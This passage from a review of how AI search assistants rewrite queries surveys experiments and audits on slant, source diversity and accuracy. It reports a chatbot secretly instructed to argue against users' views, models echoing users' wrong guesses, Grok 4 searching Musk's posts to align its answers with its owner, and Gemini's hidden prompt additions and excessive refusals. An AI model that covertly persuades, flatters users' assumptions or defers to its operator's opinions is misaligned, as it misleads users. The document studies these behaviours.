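Leung and Urminsky noticed that the AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes broadened queries by itself. It changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". Opposite Google queries had produced a larger gap in beliefs about nuclear energy than about any other topic they tested, so broadening the nuclear energy query could matter a good deal.

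But Bing did not do this consistently. In the researchers' experiment with 296 people who used it to search for information on caffeine, the narrow search effect appeared again. So two people who asked equally one-sided questions on different subjects could get quite different treatment, and neither would have had much reason to suspect it.

Newer assistants build their search queries mostly from words already in the conversation or in earlier search results. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues traced about 30% of the terms in an assistant's first queries to the user's latest prompt and about 80% to the conversation history, with some overlap. Later queries took more terms from the results of earlier searches. Only a small share of terms came from the model's own knowledge, although that share grew as the search went on. A few added words can still change the direction of a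 search, as they did when Bing added "pros and cons".

### Hidden instructions in everyday use

Effects measured minutes after a single search may shrink when people use an assistant for their own purposes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot with web search. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only briefly and when it fit naturally into the conversation.

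The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% range from about zero to 0.069. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36. Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lack of opportunity. Even after they added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. That can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. People in that 60% had few such conversations, and the chatbot raised the subject only in passing.

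When someone asks an assistant about basic income, a query rewriter can change any search on the subject. The eight-week result may therefore understate how much slanted rewriting could affect people who search for a topic. It is still a good reason not to assume that laboratory effects would hold across a whole population, most of whom rarely search for any given political issue.

A side test in the same project more closely matches the chatbot experiment on age. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed either to present it positively or to give a balanced account. Attitudes differed between the two groups by 0.168 standard deviations, less than half the effect that Leung and Urminsky found, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the topics and questions differed. Three weeks later, the difference was still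 0.101. This is some of the only evidence that a hidden change of this kind can have an effect beyond the same day.

Researchers can also slant the information an assistant finds. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants received search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, where voters rank the candidates. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, while a flattering tone had a smaller effect. People who already knew about the policy were less affected, which fits the general pattern that search influences people most on topics they know little about.

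### Whether hidden rewriting gives users what they want

A rewrite that doesn't change a user's beliefs may still help or hinder what they are trying to do. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image generation. By default, the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt given to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, typically by adding detail, before the image model ran. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested the effect of this step.

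In one experiment, 1,893 people tried to copy a target image as closely as possible. They had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned them to the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 not to change the prompt. Participants did not know that the system might rewrite their prompts.

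The researchers scored each image by how similar its embedding was to the target's. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 points with the hidden instruction, but by only 0.0069 with the usual rewriting. Rewriting therefore cancelled 58% of the newer model's benefit (95% range 40 to 76%). The loss was small in absolute terms, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed what the participant meant.

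The earlier version also shows that GPT-4 only partly followed the instruction to leave prompts alone. It still altered 59% of them, though less heavily. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical text, the final prompts scored an average of 77 against what people had typed, compared with 44 under the usual rewriting. So the experiment compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and the loss might have been larger compared with no rewriting at all.

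The other experiment asked 1,857 people to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned Vermont brewery that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. Rewriting raised the quality score by 3.2%, with a 95% range from −5.6 to 12.1%. Jahani and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement, but the result is also compatible with a small harm. The scores came from a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, which picked the better of two logos, and its choices may favor the embellishment GPT-4 adds more than a client's would.

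Rewriting thus worsened results when people had an exact goal and made little difference when many outcomes would do. Searching for one half-remembered news story is more like copying the image, while asking for holiday ideas is more like designing the logo. Participants who were copying could see the target next to every attempt and adjust their words, yet rewriting still removed more than half of the newer model's benefit. Searchers usually have no such target. Someone who asks whether coffee is bad for the heart, for example, has no correct list of pages to compare with the results.

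The comparison is limited because an image model can draw something from almost any prompt, whereas a search engine can't handle a follow-up such as "What about decaf?" without some rewriting.

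## Where the slant in a rewritten query comes from

In the experiments on hidden rewriting, researchers chose the slant of each search. In an everyday assistant, the slant may come from the user's assumption, the model's training, personal details about the user, or the operator. The wording of a query rarely shows where its slant came from. An assistant that searches for "coffee heart damage" may be repeating a worried user's assumption, reproducing a common claim from its training data, or following an instruction that the operator hasn't made public.

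### A wrong assumption in the request

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested what happens when a user suggests the wrong answer before an AI agent starts searching. They wrote 200 small fictional worlds, each with at most a few dozen very short documents. In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time correctly credit Dagny Vantiel, but three later records credit Maren Corvane. Because the names are fictional, no model could have learned the answer in training.

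Each model answered every question with and without a wrong suggestion. In the version with the suggestion, the user suggested Maren Corvane as the answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The model could then take up to eight actions. Each action either ran a search, which returned the titles and nine-word excerpts of up to three documents, or opened one document in full.

Xiao and Yu tracked the counter-evidence, meaning the documents that supported the correct answer, through three stages:

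- **Retrieved:** at least one of these documents appeared in the search results.
- **Opened:** the model opened at least one of them in full.
- **Answered:** the model gave the correct answer.

If the counter-evidence never appears in the search results, the query is probably at fault. If it appears but the model doesn't open it, the query worked and the model chose badly among the results. If the model opens it and still answers wrongly, a better query probably wouldn't have helped.

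| Model | Counter-evidence retrieved, without → with the wrong suggestion | Counter-evidence opened, without → with | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 21.2 |
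| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | None detected |

Nearly all of Luna's loss in accuracy came from opening counter-evidence less often. Without the suggestion, Luna opened counter-evidence in 151 of the 200 worlds and gave the wrong author in 19% of those, leaving about 122 correct answers. With the suggestion, it opened counter-evidence in only 41 worlds and gave the wrong author in 12% of those, leaving about 36. If Luna never answered correctly without opening counter-evidence, its accuracy would have fallen from 61% to 18%, a loss of 43 points, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. The same calculation gives a loss of about 42 points for Sol. Both models still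 used the counter-evidence well when they found it.

Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but then did not open it. When the counter-evidence appeared in its results, the model opened it 77% of the time without the suggestion and 39% of the time with the suggestion.

The other three models that lost accuracy mostly went wrong after reading the counter-evidence. When the user had suggested an answer, MiniMax named the wrong author in 45% of the worlds where it had opened counter-evidence, compared with 23% when the user had suggested nothing. The figure rose from 1% to 25% for GLM-5 and from 5% to 18% for Haiku. Yun and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect when they gave models identical medical evidence with differently worded questions.

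The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison. It gave no usable answer in 63 worlds without the suggestion and in 31 worlds with it.

### Copying the user's words into the query

Luna's queries show how it missed the counter-evidence. It included the author's name in 14% of its queries when the user had not suggested that author, and in 79% when the user had. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. For Opus 5, which lost no detectable accuracy, it rose only from 16% to 29%.

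The search tool made this habit unusually harmful because it ranked documents by matching keywords and returned only three at a time. Three documents in each world supported the wrong author, so one query containing "Maren Corvane" could return nothing else. Xiao and Yu had also given the two sides separate vocabularies so that they could classify the searches automatically. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from simple repetition of the user's words based on their results.

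A commercial search engine also matches meaning, so a search for a disputed claim will often return pages that dispute it. The 55.5-point fall in Luna's retrieval of counter-evidence is therefore probably larger than it would be on the open web. But an assistant that copied a phrase such as "engineered famine" from a user's request could still bring up unreliable sites there.

Searching for the suggested name was also a reasonable way to start, since the user had asked the model to check it. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. A rewriter that always removed the user's guess would therefore lose some of this benefit. The problem arises when the model searches for the guess but not for alternatives afterward.

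The experiment doesn't show why the models followed the user. They may have trusted the user's information, tried to please the user, or looked for support for any hypothesis they were given. Xiao and Yu tried to separate these explanations by asking models to state their own hypothesis before searching. This had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy, from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 9.5. However, a model has little reason to believe its own guess about a fictional author, so the test may understate the effect of a firm initial belief.

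Evidence from a different task suggests that models do favour their own hypotheses. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models three numbers that obeyed a hidden rule. The models could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether those sets obeyed the rule too. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and a model guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". Trying 8, 10 and 12 will produce another "yes" even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers", whereas trying 1, 2 and 3 would expose the mistake. The models often chose tests like 8, 10 and 12, which fit their guess. A query such as "coffee heart damage" tests a guess in the same way.

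### Instructions that helped and instructions that backfired

Xiao and Yu tried to counter the effect of the wrong suggestion by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. In one version, they told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the other, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table compares each model's accuracy with and without the added sentence, under the same wrong suggestion.

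| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Change when told to seek contrary evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Sol recovered nearly everything it had lost when it was told to look for contrary evidence. Telling Sol and Luna to read both sides helped less, perhaps because of how the instruction was worded. A model that has searched only for Maren Corvane may have seen only one candidate, so it can follow the instruction by reading about her.

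Opening more counter-evidence did not reliably make answers more accurate. When instructed to seek contrary evidence, GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. This gain was larger than the loss from the wrong suggestion, so the instruction probably changed how GLM-5 weighed conflicting documents in general. Under the same instruction, MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

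Jhaveri and colleagues got better results with similar instructions in the number task, raising the average rate of finding the hidden rule from 42% to 56%. They also trained models to behave as if given the instructions, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of reasoning test. Still, the MiniMax result is a good reason to test such an instruction on each model before relying on it. Xiao and Yu call their own tests of instructions exploratory, and they tested only six models.

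### When early results set the direction

A slant that starts with the user can grow as the search continues. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of two documents on the first page of results. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full and took away the search tool. Agents seem to depend more on what comes first when reading each document uses up one of a few actions. The models had only three actions in this experiment, so an agent with more might recover more often.

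The researchers also gave models a record of ten earlier search steps that had led nowhere, then asked them to continue. For comparison, they used an equally long record of searches on neutral subjects. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 87% of worlds after the neutral record but in only 23.5% after the unproductive one. Seven other models also switched less often, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the earlier work as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, so the models seem to have been influenced by the content of the searches rather than by whose work it was.

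An ordinary conversation contains a similar record of earlier searches. If a user's first question about coffee leads to three searches about heart damage, those searches and their results may still be in the model's context when the user asks something more neutral. An assistant that keeps searching along the same path could carry the old slant into the new question. Xiao and Yu did not test that situation, and the dead ends in their study were useless rather than one-sided.

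### What the model already knows

A model can also add a slant when the user's question contains none. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), Monaco, Lenti and Pierri looked for this in product recommendations. They wrote 80 questions in Italian, without naming any brand, about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with web search on and off, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched Google for its name.

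GPT's first query is the most informative part of the record because the model writes it before seeing any web page. If the query names a brand the user didn't mention, the name must have come from the model. In travel, 7% of the least popular brands that GPT mentioned in its answers were already in its first query, compared with 45% of the most popular. In insurance, the shares were 1% and 8%. For example, given a request for cheap cruises, GPT might search for two famous cruise lines by name, while a small company would have to appear in the results without being named in the search.

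These percentages cover only brands that reached the answer, so they don't show how many queries contained a brand name. The travel estimate is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% range of 19 to 63 points for the 38-point difference. But *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), which collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, also found that ChatGPT writes brands it knows into its searches. ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved, so the query limits which companies' pages it can cite.

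This finding is compatible with earlier evidence from donated conversations, in which Amani and colleagues traced only a small share of query terms to the model's own knowledge, because a brand name may be one word in an eight-word query and still determine most of the results.

The evidence that these queries cause well-known brands to dominate the answers is weaker, because those brands had about the same advantage when the models ran no queries. With web search off, a brand that people searched for ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100. With web search on, the figure was 0.89, a difference that chance could easily explain.

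Travel fits least well with the idea that the queries cause the slant. GPT put popular brands into its first query most often in travel, yet turning on search slightly reduced those brands' advantage there, from 0.70 to 0.54 answers per 100. In insurance, turning on search increased it from 0.71 to 1.52. The queries may therefore mostly reflect a preference that the model would have expressed anyway, and the pages it finds can weaken or strengthen that preference.

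The model's knowledge also matters after the search. In a separate experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank. They kept the facts on one page the same but replaced the real brand and product names with invented ones. The page's average position fell from 3.21 to 3.65, where 1 is the top and 5 the bottom. Unlike the audit, this was a controlled test, so the names caused the drop. There was no detectable difference between very well-known and less-known brand names, and both ranked higher than invented names. Even if a neutral query found a new company's page, the company would still be at a disadvantage when the model wrote its answer.

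Favouring a familiar brand can be reasonable. Famous companies may be famous because they are reliable, and someone who asks for the best travel insurance may want an established insurer. Neither the audit nor the ranking experiment compared the recommended products with an independent measure of quality. The harm is clearer for new and small companies, and for users who would have preferred them. The results also concern brands, not beliefs. A model might similarly add familiar medical or political claims to its queries, but results from questions about cruises and running shoes don't show how often that happens.

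### Personal details from memory

ChatGPT can use its memory when it writes a search query, as in OpenAI's example of the vegan looking for a restaurant. Goodwin reports in *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* that OpenAI announced the feature in its release notes of 16 April 2025 with very little explanation.

ChatGPT can draw on more details about a user than it could when its memory consisted mainly of facts that users asked it to save. In April 2025, it also began to draw on past conversations, through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which selects what to remember without the user asking. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to go out of date and can become wrong or irrelevant. If a query rewriter used an outdated memory, a person who had stopped being vegan could keep getting results for vegan restaurants.

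In June 2025, OpenAI extended a version of the same feature to free ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free users who already had memory turned on got the change automatically in most of the world, while those in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several neighbouring countries had to opt in. Two people with the same history who sent the same message could therefore get different searches because of where they lived.

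Personal details can make a search either better or more slanted. If ChatGPT remembers that a user has severe hypertension, it could turn "Is coffee bad for my heart?" into a search that finds the Japanese study of people with that condition. But if it remembers only that the user once complained about coffee causing palpitations, it could search for coffee and palpitations, adding an old worry to a question the user may have meant neutrally. The narrow search effect normally requires people to express their beliefs in each query, but memory can add a belief that they left out.

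Users can turn memory off in ChatGPT's settings. Since August 2025, they can also create a project whose conversations don't use memories from outside it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* help page gives no figure for how often memory changes a query. Unless the query is on screen, users can't easily tell which remembered detail affected a search.

### What buyer personas do to queries and sources

The audit by Monaco and colleagues gives some idea of how much personal details can matter. They asked each question by itself and again after three sentences describing the buyer's stage of life, experience and attitude to price. One persona for the sports questions had young children, had recently taken up sport and wanted to spend as little as possible.

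The engines used price words in their queries more often when the persona wanted to spend little. In travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, 86 to 96% of answers for these personas involved at least one query with a price word, compared with 25 to 46% of answers without a persona. In insurance, the share was 37 to 40% for these personas, compared with 4% without a persona.

This is hardly a distortion, because the buyer had just said that price mattered. With memory, the model may instead use a remark about money that the user made months earlier, while discussing something else. The personas show how personal details change a query once the model has them, but not whether users would want the model to use them.

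The personas also changed which sources the engines returned. The researchers measured this by using the Jaccard index to compare the sources in pairs of answers to the same question, some pairs with the same persona and some with different ones.

| Engine | Overlap when the persona is the same | Drop when the personas differ | Drop after adjusting for query similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.39 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
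| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Perplexity | 0.33 | 0.065 | 0.010 |

Even an identical request produced quite different sources each time. The index for identical requests to GPT was 0.39, which means that two answers with the same number of sources share about 5.6 out of every ten. With different personas, the index fell to about 0.32, or about 4.8 shared sources out of ten. So changing the persona replaced less than one additional source in ten.

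The last column asks how much of the drop remains when the queries are equally alike. To compare two sets of queries, the researchers matched each query with the closest one in the other set and averaged the similarity of their meanings. They then compared same-persona and different-persona pairs with equally similar queries. For GPT, the drop shrank from 0.074 to 0.030:

(0.074 − 0.030) / 0.074 = 0.59

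Differences between the queries can therefore account for about 59% of the drop in overlap for GPT, 56% for Gemini and 85% for Perplexity. This is consistent with the persona changing the query, which then changes the sources.

But it doesn't prove that explanation. The researchers controlled which persona each model received, but not how similar the queries were. An engine that searches several times can base its later queries on the pages it has found, so similar sources may produce similar queries instead of the other way round. A persona might also affect the queries and the choice of sources separately. In that case, adjusting for the queries would remove part of the drop even if the queries hadn't caused it.

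The similarity score could also cause the adjustment to underestimate the query's effect. Adding "cheap" to a query, for example, might barely change its score but bring up a different set of shops. A direct test would keep the persona the same and replace its queries with ones written for a different persona. If the sources changed as much as they do when the persona changes, the query would be the main cause.

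Personal details also reduced the model's own slant toward well-known brands. Without a persona, a brand that people searched for ten times as often appeared in 0.98 more answers out of 100. With the thrifty baseline persona, the difference fell to 0.80. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a specific budget and purpose make the engine look for a match, whereas a vague request lets it list the most famous names.

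### The company behind the assistant

An operator can influence a search through the instructions it gives the model. In February 2025, users found that Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out.

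This instruction didn't have to change the query. Grok could have used a neutral query such as "Elon Musk misinformation" and then discarded the pages that mentioned him spreading it. Anyone who inspected only the query would have missed the slant. Users found the instruction because xAI lets people read Grok's general instructions.

A better-known case followed in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then answered "Israel". In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

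The evidence suggests that Grok had no secret instruction to agree with Musk. The instructions that Willison obtained didn't mention Musk's views, and they told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. When Willison asked who "one" should support, rather than who Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison guessed that the model could identify Musk as xAI's owner and used his views to work out what its own opinion should be.

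xAI later confirmed much the same explanation. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. So the slant favoured the operator's owner, but by xAI's account it came from the model's knowledge and reasoning. An instruction to consult all sides had not prevented it.

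xAI responded by changing the instructions. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), an interim version said that automatically adopting its developers' public views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself. A later line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also told Grok to avoid searching when a question concerned its own identity or preferences, because such searches had turned up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". That rule decides whether any query runs, a choice that users are even less likely to notice than a change of wording.

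### Hidden additions to image prompts

An operator can introduce one slant while trying to correct another, as Google did with Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for pictures of historical figures got America's Founding Fathers and Viking warriors of various races. Critics including Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*), and Google stopped the tool from making images of people.

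In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two reasons for the feature's failure. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google kept the generation of images of people switched off while it worked on the feature, and promised extensive testing before turning it back on.

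In his statement, Raghavan confirms the aim and the failure but doesn't mention hidden words. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist outside Google, had found a way to make Gemini reveal the prompt it actually submitted, and saw that Google's system explicitly added words to the user's request. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* documents prompt rewriting in a separate image tool for developers. That tool adds detail and descriptive language by default, and developers can switch it off. This makes Gostev's account more plausible, though it doesn't show which words Gemini added.

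OpenAI had used the same approach earlier. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". OpenAI responded by silently adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' prompts. Leaving the prompts unchanged would have preserved a strong slant the model had learned in training. But the same kind of correction goes wrong when it applies to every request, even when the user has asked for something specific. A search rewriter that added "benefits and risks" to every health question could similarly create false balance.

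### Slant without a proven commercial motive

Assistants may put well-known brands into their queries because popular brands appear more often in the text that models learn from. This explanation is simpler than commercial influence, which is the easiest motive to suspect. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, models favoured popular brands even with web search off and no instructions from an operator. The audit measured only how often brands appeared and included no information about payments, so it can't show whether commercial influence played a part.

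The researchers ran the audit through the companies' developer interfaces, which may leave out instructions that the consumer apps contain. If a company had told its app to favour a paying partner, they could have missed it.

OpenAI has commercial relationships that could give it a reason to steer queries toward its partners. Its help page says that ChatGPT can show available restaurant tables from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. It also says that a website can't guarantee itself top placement in ChatGPT search. A partnership isn't evidence that a company has steered queries. More direct evidence would be an instruction to name a partner, or a partner's name becoming much more common in the queries soon after a deal, with no similar rise for its competitors.

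## What rewriting does to the range of information people see

An assistant can rewrite millions of requests in the same way, so rewriting may affect a whole society as well as individual users. People worry that it could cause polarization, in which people see different information and their opinions move further apart, or the opposite, homogenization, in which everyone sees the same few sources.

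Rewriting could make the information people see more similar or more varied. Suppose one person asks about coffee's benefits for the heart and another asks about its risks. If an assistant rewrites both requests as "coffee and heart health", both people get the same pages. An assistant that draws on its memory of each user could also turn identical requests into different queries.

### Five parts of epistemic health

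A society's epistemic health is how well its members can form accurate beliefs, and correct mistaken ones, from the information that reaches them. Researchers can measure several parts of it, but not all of it with a single number.

| Part | What it means | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | People's beliefs fit the best evidence | Share of factual questions that people answer correctly |
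| Breadth for each person | Each person sees several topics and viewpoints | Number of viewpoints in one person's results |
| Diversity between people | People as a group draw on many sources | Number of different pages the whole group sees |
| Shared factual base | People have some information in common | Average overlap between two people's pages |
| Ability to check | People can find and judge the evidence behind an answer | Share of people who can trace a claim to its source |

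Each person can see a narrow range of information even when the group sees a wider one. Suppose 1,000 people search for information about a proposed tax. Half type a query in favour of it and see the same ten supportive pages, while the other half type a query against it and see the same ten critical pages. This is the narrow search effect. Nobody sees both sides, but the group as a whole sees twenty pages.

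Suppose an assistant silently rewrites every query as "pros and cons", which returns five of the supportive pages and five of the critical ones. Everyone sees both sides, but the group sees only ten pages in total. A third option is to give each person a different random selection of five pages from each side.

| What the assistant does | People who see both sides | Pages seen by the whole group | Average Jaccard index for two people |
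|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the one-sided queries | None | 20 | About 1/2 |
| Gives everyone the same "pros and cons" results | All | 10 | 1 |
| Gives each person a different mix of both sides | All | 20 | About 1/3 |

The varied mix does best on breadth and diversity, but it leaves people with the least in common. None of the three is clearly best for accuracy. If the critical pages all repeat a false claim, both rewrites expose 500 more people to it. With the shared list, an error on one page reaches everyone, but a correction on that page would too.

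### How much AI search changes the pages

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, audited search systems by comparing their results for the same 11,500 queries in December 2025. The audit covered Google's ordinary first page, its AI Overviews, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with web search on. Google showed an overview for 51.5% of the queries sampled from real users.

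For the 7,439 queries where all three systems gave sources, the average Jaccard index was 0.18 between the overviews and the ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and the overviews. Each system returned about nine sources per query, so an index of 0.18 means two systems shared fewer than three sources, and 0.11 means they shared about two.

Chance explains only part of this. When the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice at the same time, the index between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for the overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Results differed much more between systems than between two runs of the same system.

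But people who used different search engines saw different pages long before AI answers existed. The researchers also compared Google with Bing using rank-biased overlap, a similar score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top results. Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with Google's own AI overviews (0.23). Differences in what people see matter more now because far more people use AI answers than ever used Bing.

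*Answer Bubbles* seems at first to contradict these figures. In that audit, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and compared the 100 websites each system cited most. The lists for Google's overviews and its ordinary results overlapped by 68%. The list for GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped with each of those by only about a quarter.

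The 68% and the 0.18 measure different things. Huang and colleagues pooled the websites from all the queries, whereas Grossman and colleagues compared exact pages for one query at a time. Two systems may both rely heavily on Wikipedia and Reddit yet cite different pages for almost every question. Comparing exact pages can also exaggerate differences, because different pages may contain the same facts.

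The third large audit, by Kirsten and colleagues, suggests that this happens often. On average, 53% of the websites that Google's overviews used were missing from the ordinary top ten, and 27% were missing even from the top 100. Yet the AI systems covered 71 to 78% of the concepts the researchers had identified for each query, no more than the 78% covered by the first page of ordinary results. Ordinary search did better on ambiguous queries such as "what is an example of inequality?", where a single answer tends to settle on one meaning.

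### Which sources gain and lose

AI search is more likely than ordinary search to list a less popular website first. Grossman and colleagues found that the first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in the AI overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. This adds diversity but may reduce accuracy, since both AI systems also cited government and educational sites less often.

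*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern for medical questions. Google's overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the ordinary top five. They relied more on commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results more often came from government health services and academic health systems. This is a reason for concern, although pages from either kind of source can be accurate or out of date.

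For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues checked the sources against a credibility rating that covered about half of them. The share with questionable ratings was about the same in ordinary search (10.6%) and the overviews (11.4%), and somewhat higher in Gemini (15.0%).

Products also differ in the sources they cite. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, social media and forums supplied 13.4% of the ordinary results and 8.5% of the overviews' citations, but only 0.1% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with search. A person who switched from Google to that system would read more from encyclopedias and news agencies and almost nothing from Reddit.

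### How one answer handles disagreement

A list of links can show that sources disagree, but an answer usually has to settle the disagreement or describe it. Kirsten and colleagues tested this with questions that allowed only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer. All ten ordinary search results supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions. Of the AI answers, 55% were "yes", 19% were "no" and 26% were mixed.

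This comparison is slightly biased against the AI systems, because there are many ways for ten results to contradict one another, and a single answer can still present both sides. Some of the questions also have one correct answer, so contradictions among the results may only mean that some are wrong.

The AI answers were unstable too. When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, with the models on their least random settings where possible, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system. For example, Google's overview first gave the correct answer that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then gave the opposite answer. Two people with the same question may therefore get opposite answers by chance, even without personalization.

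Some AI answers take sides on questions that have no agreed answer. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of the overviews for debate questions, such as whether robots should be included in the military, began with "yes" or "no", compared with 5.6% for Gemini.

The wording of an answer can also hide uncertainty. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of the text in Google's overviews. Words such as "always" also fell, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in Google's overviews, although the researchers describe the systems as preserving confident language. The shift towards confidence was therefore modest, and a model that has just found evidence may have good reason to hedge less.

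An answer can also draw on a narrower range of sources than its citations suggest. Huang and colleagues estimated how much of each answer each cited page supported. In Google's overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them, while Wikipedia scored about 5 points above. The scoring method favoured long pages, which may explain some of this, since forum posts are often short.

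### An experiment at The Washington Post

The audits compared what systems return, but not what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomized experiment that comes closer to measuring reading. For 38 days in October and November 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 people who used its website's search to two groups. Both groups searched the same archive, but one saw an ordinary list of articles and the other saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

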